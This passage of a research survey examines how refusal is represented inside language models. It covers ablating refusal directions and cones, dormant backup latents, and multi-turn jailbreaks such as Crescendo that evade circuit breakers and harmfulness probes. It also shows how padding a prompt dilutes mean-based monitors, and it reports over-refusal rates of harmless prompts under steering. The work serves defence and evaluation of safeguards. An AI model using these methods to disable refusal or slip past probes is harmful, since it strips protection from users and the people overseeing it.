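| Separate harm from the decision to refuse | Harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, checked with the inverted question | The same prompts, plus reworded ones | May respond to alarming words |
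| Get a direction with fewer side effects | Refusal Direction Optimization | Gradients, over 1,000 prompts of each kind, and target replies | Targets come from difference-in-means |
| See which concepts lead to refusal | SAE latents, filtered by similarity and then attribution | A trained autoencoder for the model | Misses latents unlike the known refusal direction |
| Find components that stay active under known attacks | Tracing to attention heads and comparing overlap | Refused requests paired with successful attacks | Few pairs in well-defended models, and persistence may not affect behaviour |

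## Testing whether refusal features are independent

The search methods can produce several candidate refusal features, and the proposal requires some of them to keep working when an attack disables others. This property, redundancy, is easy to confuse with orthogonality and representational independence. Two directions are orthogonal if they lie at right angles, which a researcher can check from the vectors without running the model. Representational independence depends on what the model's layers do with those vectors, and redundancy depends on how the model replies. Features can be orthogonal without being representationally independent, and representationally independent without being redundant.

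### Why right angles are not enough

Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and direction A measures the first and direction B the second. At some layer the activation is (3, 1). The next layer adds half of the first number to the second, which gives (3, 2.5). If a researcher ablates A before that next layer, the activation becomes (0, 1), the layer adds zero, and B stays at 1 instead of rising to 2.5. Ablating A therefore reduces B's final value by 60%, even though the two directions are at right angles.

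The ablation itself didn't touch B, which still read 1 immediately afterwards. That much follows from the geometry. For any two perpendicular directions $r$ and $v$ of length one,

$$r^{\top}\big(x - v v^{\top}x\big) = r^{\top}x$$

But this equation covers a single layer. B lost its reading one layer later, because that layer computes part of B from A.

Real models also behave this way. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger's team searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. They then ablated each direction in turn while running a model on 128 harmful instructions, and tracked the other direction through all the layers. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

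The researchers therefore proposed a stricter condition. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent over a set of layers $L$ if, for every layer $l$ in the set,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the activation in a normal run, and $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation at the same layer in a run with $\mu$ ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. Cosine similarity divides the activation's component along a direction by the length of the whole activation, so it measures what share of the activation lies along that direction. Because the condition applies at every layer, it detects effects that appear only after several layers.

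Ablating one direction shortens the activation, which raises its cosine with the remaining directions. In the two-number example, removing A raises B's cosine from 0.64 to 1, even though B's raw reading falls. When activations have thousands of numbers, removing one direction usually changes the length very little, so the distortion is small. A careful tester would still record the raw reading alongside the cosine.

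To find directions that come close to meeting the condition, the researchers added a penalty to Refusal Direction Optimization, their gradient-based search. With $r$ for the new direction and $v$ for an existing one, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepInd}} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\Big[\big(\cos(x^{(l)}, r) - \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(v)}, r)\big)^2 + \big(\cos(x^{(l)}, v) - \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(r)}, v)\big)^2\Big]$$

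The penalty is zero when neither ablation changes the other direction's cosine. The researchers gave it a weight of 200, compared with 1 for the search's ablation term. They applied it only to the first 90% of the layers, because it constrained the model's replies too much when applied close to the output. For each further direction, they summed the penalty over the directions they had already found. Results varied a lot between runs, so they trained five candidates each time and kept the one that disabled refusal best.

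### Refusal cones

The same study offers a second way to look for several refusal directions, which is to search for a whole region of them. A refusal cone is the set of all mixtures of a few perpendicular basis directions, with no negative amounts:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two basis directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The amount of each direction in a mixture can't be negative, because moving backwards along a refusal direction would weaken refusal. Every direction in the cone, including mixtures, should pass the usual addition and ablation tests. The search adjusts the basis until the basis directions and random mixtures of them pass these tests.

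Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it, one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, but this increase was slower in larger models. Qwen 2.5 14B has 5,120 numbers per activation and the 1.5B version has 1,536, so the larger model may have more room for separate directions.

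Different directions in a cone also worked on different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers sampled a few directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. This disabled refusal more often than ablating one optimised direction and sampling the same number of replies at random. The advantage disappeared with many samples, because random variation alone then produced a compliant reply.

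The researchers looked for directions whose removal makes refusal fail, which excludes any feature with a working backup. Finding a five-dimensional cone therefore doesn't show that a model has five independent safeguards.

A cone can also arise from a single mechanism. For example, a model might add its readings along two perpendicular directions and refuse if the sum exceeds 4. If a harmful request produces readings of 3 and 2, the sum is 5 and the model refuses. Ablating either direction leaves 2 or 3, so the model complies. Ablating any mixture of the two has the same effect, so they form a two-dimensional cone even though the model uses only one sum and one threshold. If the threshold were 1.5 instead, the readings and the angle between the directions would be the same, but each reading would be enough by itself, so the model would still refuse with one direction ablated.

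If no layer computes one reading from the other, the two directions can be representationally independent in both versions. Independence therefore does not establish how the model combines its features, and whether the model still refuses after losing one depends on how they are combined.

### Links in a chain or backups

Using the independence penalty, the researchers found several refusal directions in each model, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those found before it. Ablating any one of them produced harmful answers much more often than ablating a random direction. Ablating directions found later produced harmful answers less often, either because the added constraints made the search harder or because the model had few such directions.

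To check whether text alone could suppress one of these directions, they ran an automated search for strings that, when appended to harmful prompts, would lower the reading along the first independent direction and get the model to comply. The strings lowered the reading considerably and got the model to comply with 36% of prompts, about the same as ablating the direction. Because the search also optimised for compliance directly, other features may account for some of the 36%. But the model evidently uses this direction on real inputs, and an attacker can lower the reading without access to the activations.

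Ablating an independent direction leaves the standard refusal direction about as strongly expressed as before, but the model still stops refusing roughly a third of harmful prompts. This is a problem for the proposal, because it means that refusing those prompts required both directions and the standard one could not take over when the other was removed.

The chain comparison explains only part of the data. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more independent directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, and ablating four raised it above the rate for ablating the difference-in-means direction. This result falls between a pure chain, where ablating more directions after the first would add nothing, and pure backups, where refusal would hold until the last direction was ablated.

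A simple calculation helps in reading such results. If ablating direction $i$ alone breaks refusal on a share $a_i$ of prompts, and the shares are unrelated to each other, then ablating $k$ directions together should break refusal on

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1 - a_i)$$

If ablating either of two directions stops the model from refusing 36% of prompts, ablating both would stop it from refusing 59% if the effects were independent. A higher measured figure suggests some backup, meaning that the model still refuses some prompts after losing either direction but not after losing both. A lower figure suggests that the directions fail on the same prompts. The study reports joint ablation for only one small model. The steady rise in that model's figure as more directions are ablated could mean that different prompts depend on different directions. It could equally mean that the model adds up its readings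 along the directions, as in the threshold example, and that some prompts are further above the threshold than others.

Coalson and Hong state the chain reading most plainly. From their single-direction ablations, they conclude that whatever redundancy standard models have is "not functional".

They also showed why joint ablation matters by fine-tuning two versions of Llama-3-8B to keep refusing under ablation. During training, one version had all previously found refusal directions removed, and the other had only the latest removed. Each version ended up with ten known directions. Adding these one at a time to harmless prompts hardly separated the two versions, since five directions in each pushed the share of prompts answered below 80%. When all ten were ablated together, attack success was 1% in the version trained with all previous directions removed and 97% in the version trained with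 only the latest removed.

The 1% result shows only that something backs up the known directions. A model that still refuses after losing ten directions must be refusing by some other means, which the search hadn't found. Five of the ten also had readings near zero on every kind of prompt, so ablating them removed almost nothing. To show that a particular direction is a backup, a researcher would have to remove all the others and leave that one in place.

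At least one model trained in the ordinary way doesn't fit the chain reading either. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it replies. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), ablating a refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals on held-out requests into coherent answers. Ablating a direction taken from the last token of the reasoning turned none. Ablating a third direction, averaged over the reasoning, stopped refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent.

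No single direction found with difference-in-means is necessary for refusal in GPT-OSS-20B. The model might have separate backup mechanisms, or it might spread one mechanism over many directions. Difference-in-means might also have missed the direction that matters. Removing several directions together could help distinguish these explanations, but the reported tests removed one at a time.

### Eleven directions with one trade-off

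A natural way to find backup refusal directions is to look for a separate direction in each kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad et al.) does this by computing a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories. Some categories concern harm, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others concern requests that are incomplete, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat the model as a human being. One covers harmless prompts that only look dangerous.

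The paper reports that two categories' directions in Gemma-2-9B typically have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, but the full matrix ranges from −0.06 to 0.92, with nearly half the pairs above 0.6. The directions for categories about harm are similar to each other, as are those for categories about unclear or impossible requests. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95.

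The researchers then added each direction at several strengths and tested the model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They report nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal whichever direction they used. Their main comparison only weakly supports this, because at the strength they chose for Gemma, the model refused almost every prompt, including the harmless ones. At a lower strength of 30, over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction.

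One direction can act more strongly than another without offering a better trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. At strength 30, the direction for help with crime made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful and 66% of harmless prompts. The direction for requests that treat the model as human needed twice the strength to reach 100% and 66%. At the same rate of over-refusal, the two directions are practically interchangeable, which is better evidence for a shared control than the saturated figures are.

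The directions mostly changed the style of the refusal. Steering Gemma with the human-being direction produced refusals that cited the model's own limits, such as having no body, in all 25 test cases. The direction for inappropriate topics produced refusals on safety or ethical grounds in all 25.

The researchers use sparse autoencoders to explain the shared effect. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless ones that the model answered. At layer 20 of Gemma, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 latents. A list that long must include many latents with little bearing on refusal, so the overlap is suggestive at best. The steering results are stronger evidence that 11 distinct directions act through a common mechanism.

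Ablation gave different results. In Gemma, ablating any one category's direction turned at most 14% of the model's refusals into compliance, and for most categories less than 4%. Ablating a single direction computed from 32 other harmful prompts turned 76%. Gemma's refusals therefore did depend heavily on one direction, which the category directions failed to capture, so their weak effect doesn't show that the other ten compensated each time. The source of the prompts doesn't explain the gap, because one of the ineffective directions came from the same dataset as the effective one.

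When an ablation fails to stop a model from refusing, the model may have a backup mechanism, or the ablation may have removed the wrong thing. The result also depends on which refused requests happen to be used to find the direction. For Qwen-7B, the researchers drew five random samples of 33 refused requests across all the categories, and the resulting directions reversed between 17% and 64% of refusals.

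Joad and colleagues found refusals that don't depend on the safety direction. After they ablated that direction in Gemma, the model refused none of the test requests about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34% to 45% of the incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and human-being requests. So Gemma has more than one mechanism for refusing, but those that remain handle problems like a missing attachment and don't provide a backup against requests for help with fraud.

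*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar division inside Gemma-2-9B's refusal direction, between a component tied to harmful content and one tied to questions about the model itself. At layer 9, ablating the self-related component had a moderate effect, but ablating the harm component had almost none. The harm component's effect appeared only at layer 20. By layer 31, removing it also affected replies to questions about the model, which the paper attributes to late layers that produce the wording of refusals in general. Features that are separate in the middle layers can therefore share a stage near the end of the network. A test of independence that stops at the middle layers would miss this stage, which an attacker could target whatever the reason for the refusal.

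### Dormant latents and self-repair

These searches could miss a true backup, because it might be inactive until something else fails. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found such latents in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they looked for a small set of latents that made the model comply when ablated. They started with the latents closest to the refusal direction, then pruned those whose removal barely changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I". This left 110 latents in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

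77 of the Llama latents and 1,656 of the Gemma latents were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Leaving these inactive latents out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts on which it worked from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. Setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, so ablating the active latents probably switched the inactive ones on, and these kept the model refusing.

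This is the most direct evidence of backup in models with ordinary safety training. In Llama, though, about three-quarters of the dormant latents became active on the fixed tokens of the chat template, and nearly all of those did so on the marker that opens every text. A model reads from left to right, so its activation at the opening marker can't depend on the user's request or anything else that follows. Only an ablation at that marker could have switched the latents on there. A backup that works this way would help against someone who edits the activations, but no message from a user could activate it.

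In Gemma, the dormant latents became active on a wider range of tokens, which makes them more plausible backups. When the researchers forced them on during a harmless question about meditation, Gemma described meditation as harmful, and at higher values it refused to answer. Llama only repeated the word "no". The automatic descriptions of the latents don't explain much, since many refer to punctuation or programming syntax.

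As a control, the study ablated an equal number of randomly chosen active latents. Llama then complied on no prompts and Gemma on five, so the selected sets matter as a whole. A better control for the dormant latents would be to add random dormant ones to the ablation and check whether they raise compliance as much. Prakash and colleagues also warn that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their latents, so the list of backups might change with the autoencoder.

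Their finding is related to self-repair, also called the Hydra effect, in which parts of a network compensate for the loss of another part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied how models recall facts and found that disabling one attention layer led another to increase its effect. The paper left open whether the same happens with features, and the dormant refusal latents suggest that it does. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual attention heads on general text. It occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was noisy and restored only part of what was lost.

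A later study questions whether self-repair involves backups at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that seem to compensate are often at work all along, pushing against the component that the researcher removes. When it goes, the opposition eases, and this looks like help arriving. Their evidence comes from models judging statements true or false. Instead of deleting the signal that carries the verdict, they varied it in steps, with a dose $\lambda$ of 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a downstream component $r$ was close to a straight line:

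$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ marks a counterweight, a component whose support for the verdict grows steadily as the main signal weakens. Support from an emergency backup would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some level, then rise. Of the 81 components examined across four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at two doses in between, typically to within 9% of the component's range.

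Ahmad and colleagues studied one task, measured at a single token, so their account may not apply to refusal. But the difference matters to a defender because jailbreaks usually weaken the refusal signal without removing it. A counterweight would respond in proportion to the weakening, while a feature that switches on only after near-total loss might stay off as the model complies. An autoencoder can make the first kind of feature look like the second, because a latent stays at zero until its input crosses a threshold, even if the input has been rising steadily.

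### A test protocol

These studies suggest how a developer could test a set of candidate features for redundancy.

1. Separate the data before starting. Use some families of attack to choose the features and different families to test them, because a feature chosen for staying active under an attack will look robust to that attack. When Joad's team compared the effects of ablating different directions, they used test prompts that they had kept apart from all those used to build the directions. Repeat the search with several random samples of prompts too, given how much the Qwen-7B results depended on the draw.

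2. Ablate each feature alone and record the others at every layer. This measures representational independence. Check the replies at the same time, since GPT-OSS-20B shows that an ablation can end refusal by ruining the output. A judge that looks only for the absence of refusal phrases would count that as a success.

3. Ablate the features together, then all but one. Five features have 31 possible combinations, which is manageable. With ten there are 1,023, so a developer would have to settle for the singles, the full set and the ten runs that leave one feature in place. Those last runs are the direct test of whether each feature can maintain refusal without the others.

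4. Compare with controls that remove as much as the real ablation does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so ablating it changes almost nothing and any meaningful direction will beat it. A fairer control is the difference between two harmless topics, chosen so that its ablation removes a similar amount.

5. Weaken the features in steps. Reducing a reading by a quarter, a half and three-quarters is closer to what jailbreaks do than deleting it, and it shows whether a backup responds early enough to help.

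For two features that break refusal on shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of prompts when ablated alone, the results can be read as follows.

| Attack success with one ablated | With both ablated | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | About the same | Links in a chain |
| Moderate | About $1-(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$ | Different prompts depend on different features |
| Close to the normal rate | Much higher | Backups for each other |
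| Close to the normal rate | Close to the normal rate | Refusal runs through something else |

Even a clear result in the third row has to be tested against real attacks, because a single attack may weaken both features. In the version of Llama-3-8B that Coalson and Hong trained with all known directions removed, five refusal directions were active on harmful prompts. One automated attack lowered all five by 10% to 15%. Two other attacks lowered the first two directions by more than half and the remaining three by 25% to 45%. The researchers stress that no attack suppressed all five completely, but the readings fell together, so a developer can't estimate the chance of losing every feature by multiplying the chances of losing each one.

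## Tracking refusal features through a conversation

A refusal feature that withstands one hostile message may still weaken over a long conversation. Ablation tests on single requests can't reveal this, so a researcher has to replay whole conversations through the model and measure the same feature at each turn. The result depends heavily on which tokens the researcher measures and what they compare the measurement with. Two studies that made different choices seem to disagree about whether harm becomes harder or easier to detect as an attack goes on.

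### Choosing tokens and controls

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that text placed after a request can change the activations at the start of the reply but not those at the request itself, because the model processes text from left to right. Likewise, activations at the second user message stay the same however the conversation continues, so researchers have to read activations at tokens from turn six to learn how the model represents the conversation at that point.

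Within a turn, the researcher can read activations at the end of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness direction, or at the template tokens after it, where they found the refusal direction. Activations at the tokens of the model's answer can also be read. They show how the model represents what it is writing, but by then it has already begun to comply.

The reading at each turn is again the activation's component along the feature's direction. If the feature persists, this reading should stay high on every turn where the model ought to refuse. An alternative is to measure how the activation changes between turns. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which describes a filter against privacy violations, defines activation velocity as the difference between the activations at successive turns, taken at the same token position. This measure is meant to catch conversations that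 drift towards a violation even though each message looks harmless.

A reading can fall for several reasons. By turn six, the text is longer, the earlier turns have introduced new content, and the latest message probably doesn't resemble a direct request. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) separated these causes by giving the model four versions of each conversation.

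| Version | What to compare it with | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | The direct request by itself | The attack as a whole changes the reading |
| Latest user message only | Full history | Earlier turns change the reading |
| Harmless filler turns, then the direct request | The direct request by itself | Length or the number of turns changes the reading |
| Whole conversation in one user message | Full history | Turn boundaries change the reading |

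For example, suppose a refusal feature's activation is 5 on a direct request and 0.5 at the end of an attack. If the activation is still 4.5 when the direct request follows five filler turns, conversation length explains little of the drop. If the activation is 1 on the attack's last message alone, that message's wording explains most of the drop. But if it is 5 on that message alone, the earlier turns must have caused the drop.

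Length needs its own control because many monitors average over tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe scores each of the $n$ tokens in a prompt with a weight vector $w$ and takes the mean:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

If the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, their mean is 10. Adding 9,900 tokens of harmless code that score zero lowers the mean to 0.1, even if the harmful tokens' scores don't change. The mean probe missed 13.7% of short attacks, 63.3% of multi-turn attacks and 99.1% of attacks buried in very long prompts.

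The researchers' preferred probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Keeping the highest score can cause many false positives, however, and another probe that did so flagged 44% of those harmless prompts. The preferred probe still missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 8.6% of short ones, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. Dilution therefore accounts for much of the failure on long prompts, but multi-turn attacks seem to be harder to detect for some other reason too.

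### Circuit breakers and benign-looking answers

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) looked for that difficulty in the tokens of the model's answer. It compared Llama-3-8B with a version that has circuit breakers, a defence that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024.

Circuit breakers act on the model's representation of harmful text instead of training it to write a refusal. During fine-tuning, developers keep a frozen copy of the original model and run both models on the same harmful exchanges. With $R$ and $R_{\text{cb}}$ for the original and modified models' activations on the tokens of the harmful reply, the loss is

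$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(R,\, R_{\text{cb}})\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the modified activations are at right angles to the original ones. A second loss keeps activations on ordinary conversations close to their original values. If the modified model begins to produce harmful content, its activations no longer support a coherent continuation, and the output can become repeated words. The protection therefore depends on the model representing its own output similarly to the harmful examples from training.

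Zou's team tested circuit breakers against kinds of single-turn attack that were not used in training, and reported that they cut the average success rate to 3.8%. Bullwinkel's team used Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that begins with harmless questions and builds on the model's own replies. They automated the attack, using one model to conduct the conversation and another to judge the result. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals, and found that 54.2% of the scored attacks on the model with circuit breakers succeeded.

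The 3.8% and 54.2% figures come from different experiments with different goals and judges. It is fairer to compare 54.2% with the same automated attack's 64.2% success rate against the original model, which means circuit breakers lowered Crescendo's success rate by only ten percentage points. The effect varied widely by goal. For one goal involving weapons, success fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, while for another it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. Each goal had at most 20 attempts, so some of this variation is probably chance.

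The researchers trained probes on activations from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 ordinary single-turn exchanges, treating each token of a reply as one example. On held-out tokens, the probes were 99.7% accurate for the original model and 99.9% accurate for the one with circuit breakers. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers split the tokens at random, which can put tokens from the same reply in both the training and test sets.

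They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and fed the model each one's final, harmful answer after only the last user message, then after the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. The scored words never change, so any change in the reading must come from the text before them.

As the researchers added history, the probes classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. In four of the five conversations, the sharpest drop came with the first additional turn. With the full conversation included, the probes classified most of the answer as benign in both models. When the researchers kept the same answer but replaced the gradual conversation before it with a direct statement of the harmful goal, the share of tokens classified as harmful consistently rose.

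Two further tests narrowed down the cause. Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly identical readings, so the turn markers mattered little. Blocking attention to the model's earlier replies made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations but had much less effect in others, so in at least some attacks the earlier replies help make the final answer look benign.

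Bullwinkel's team suggests that no message in a Crescendo attack has enough explicitly harmful context to move the model out of a benign region, so the attack triggers neither refusal nor the circuit breakers. This fits the results, but the probes were trained on harmful answers to harmful requests, so they may partly measure how openly the user asked for harmful content. The researchers acknowledge they can't be sure the probes capture the model's own concept of harm.

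The sample is also small. The researchers carried out the five attacks by hand because the automated judge didn't always agree with them about what counted as success. All five succeeded, so without failed attacks for comparison, we can't tell whether a benign reading distinguishes success from failure. The experiment also had no filler turns, so it's unclear how much of the drop any added text would have caused. In other attacks, the answer doesn't always look benign throughout. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports jailbreaks whose activations begin near the benign region and drift towards the harmful one as the model writes.

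### Harm that becomes easier to detect

Husieva and Alvarez took their measurements at the end of the attacker's message instead of in the answer, and found that harmfulness became easier to detect as the conversation went on. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B under Crescendo and two other automated attack frameworks, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. ActorAttack approaches the goal through a network of related characters, while X-Teaming has several models plan a strategy and then carry it out.

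The researchers used 100 harmful goals as training data, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic. Subtracting within pairs is meant to cancel the topic, so that the resulting direction doesn't just reflect whether a conversation is about, for example, chemistry. Each framework made 20 attempts of up to ten turns at every harmful goal, and the harmless goals produced ordinary dialogues. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the final turn of these conversations. For comparison, they computed a second direction from the same goals stated directly and a third from the goals stated after filler turns.

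They measured how well each direction separated harmful from harmless conversations with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ignoring ties, this is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

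Separation improved from the early turns to the late ones, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was strongest in the middle and late layers. The direction computed from conversations gave the best separation, while those computed from direct requests, with or without filler turns, varied more and were less reliable in early layers. Showing the model only the latest message generally weakened the separation, which indicates that the earlier turns contribute information.

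Compressing the conversation into one message also weakened it. Bullwinkel found that compression made almost no difference, but the two studies measured representations at different tokens. Turn boundaries might affect how a model represents the end of a user's message without much affecting how it represents an answer that is already written.

Directions from different attack frameworks had low to moderate cosine similarity, and the X-Teaming direction was close to perpendicular to the other two. A direction from one framework could still detect attacks from another to some extent, though it usually worked best on attacks from its own framework. A harmfulness direction derived from Crescendo conversations therefore may not reliably detect other multi-turn attacks.

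The harmfulness directions were also only weakly aligned with a direction that the researchers call refusal-related. They computed it by subtracting the average for failed attacks from the average for successful ones. A judge decided whether each attack succeeded based on the conversation's final answer, so a failed attack might have ended in a refusal or just in an unhelpful answer. The weak alignment is therefore compatible with Zhao's separation of harmfulness and refusal, but supports it only modestly.

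Husieva and Alvarez conclude from these results that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They made no interventions, so the experiment can't show whether the model uses the signal that their directions detect. The test was also fairly easy because the 50 harmless goals were mostly everyday questions, such as how to cook a turkey. A direction that responded to sensitive subjects in general would do well on it. Later messages in an attack also tend to state the goal more openly, which the researchers suggest may explain the improvement.

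### How both results can be true

The two studies differ in their training data as well as their tokens. Bullwinkel's team trained probes on single-turn exchanges and kept them fixed, while Husieva and Alvarez got their best results by fitting new directions to conversations.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and a direct request gives (4, 0) if it is harmful and (0, 0) if it is harmless. A monitor that flags any activation whose first number is above 2 classifies these requests perfectly. Now suppose harmful conversations give (1, 3) and harmless ones give (1, 0). The monitor flags neither, because the first number is 1 in both cases. But harm can still be detected from the second number, so a researcher who fits a new direction to the conversations will choose (0, 1), which separates them completely.

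The scoring also differs. Bullwinkel's team counted the tokens that fell on the harmful side of a fixed boundary, while the AUROC depends only on ranks. If a feature's score drops from 5 to 2 on harmful conversations and from 1 to −2 on harmless ones, the AUROC stays at 1, but a monitor with its threshold at 3 would catch every harmful conversation before the drop and none after it.

The fixed feature matters more to the proposal than the new one, because a model's weights don't change during a conversation. If the model's later layers learned to trigger refusal from the first number in the example, a strong signal in the second number won't make it refuse, even if a new probe can easily find that signal. The new direction wouldn't be a refusal feature that had persisted, but a developer could still use it to build an external monitor or train the model to respond to it.

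A better test would apply a frozen reader and a newly fitted one to the same tokens in each conversation. If only the new reader works, the signal has moved. If neither works, the signal has disappeared or taken a form neither can detect. If the frozen reader still works while the model complies, the failure lies between recognising harm and refusing. The attention heads that stay active in Yin and colleagues' successful attacks need the same test over several turns.

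The available studies cover only part of this. Bullwinkel's team didn't refit their probes to conversations. Husieva and Alvarez didn't read answer tokens, but they did find that directions derived from direct requests were less reliable than those derived from conversations, which is what a partial shift in the signal would produce.

### Directions that change their meaning

A study of factuality, rather than refusal, gives more direct evidence that a fixed direction can fail partway through a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with an answer already filled in, and trained a classifier on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to predict whether the answer was true.

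They then replayed conversations before asking the questions. In one, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, the classifier still worked about as well on basic science questions, but on questions about chakras it scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

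The reversal happened even though the researchers had included training examples in which the user tells the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. These examples were meant to guard against finding a direction that tracked only which answer the model was expected to give, not factuality, which could otherwise explain the reversal. Such a direction would have failed on those examples.

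Other comparisons suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the subject. Conversations scripted by other models had similar effects, but a story that was clearly fiction changed the readings much less. When two sides argued about whether the model was conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The researchers take this as evidence of role-playing rather than a lasting change in what the model knows. How such shifts in persona affect refusal is a separate question.

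If harmfulness directions behave this way, testing a feature with a standard set of harmful requests halfway through a conversation could give false reassurance. The feature might classify those requests correctly but misclassify requests on the subject the attacker has been working on, just as the factuality direction worked on science but not on chakras. A tester would need to include requests on that subject too.

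The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than in the 27-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Much of the work on refusal features uses models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it may underestimate the problem in larger ones.

Lampinen's team also found that steering along a fixed direction could have opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. This didn't happen in every conversation they tried, and they used different token positions from those in the classifier experiments. Still, the result suggests that adding a constant vector at every turn to strengthen refusal might weaken it at some turns.

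### The refusal direction over several turns

Harmfulness might persist while refusal fades, so the refusal direction should be measured separately. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked it in Llama-3-8B during role-play attacks. At the final layer, its reading was 2.35 for the direct harmful request, then fell to 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. Under two other attack frameworks, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, the reading stayed clearly positive.

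Li's team describes this as a steady decay caused by the model conditioning on its own earlier replies. But about 94% of the fall happened at the first turn, before there was much history to condition on. The request already had a role and softer wording by then, so the measurements fit a sudden effect of reframing better than a gradual decay. Testing the later messages without their history would show how much that history adds.

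A low refusal reading doesn't identify an attack either. The researchers note that harmless conversations, such as technical discussions and creative writing, also have low readings. This is expected, since the model has nothing to refuse in them.

A small experiment in *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a filler-turn control for the refusal direction. The method steers the model towards refusing and then offering a safe alternative, but only when an internal gate opens. The gate opens when the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the prompt's last token, averaged across all layers, is above zero. On direct harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B from two standard sets, the gate opened 93.0% of the time. When the researchers put one harmless question on a related subject, and the model's answer, before each request, the rate fell to 89.5%.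 It fell from 94% to 88% on one set and from 92% to 91% on the other.

So one harmless exchange barely changes the refusal reading when the final request is explicit. This mildly supports the view that the collapse in Li's attacks came from how they presented the request, not simply from having an earlier turn. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and measures. Kwon's team calls its two-turn setting minimal, and its results are weak evidence about a conversation of ten or twenty turns in which the user never makes an explicit request.

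### Testing on real conversations

A reading that stays high throughout an attack helps a monitor only if it is lower in ordinary conversations. Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* that the choice of ordinary conversations can change the result completely. They tested GradSafe, a detector that uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient describes how changing each of the model's weights would affect the probability of a given reply.

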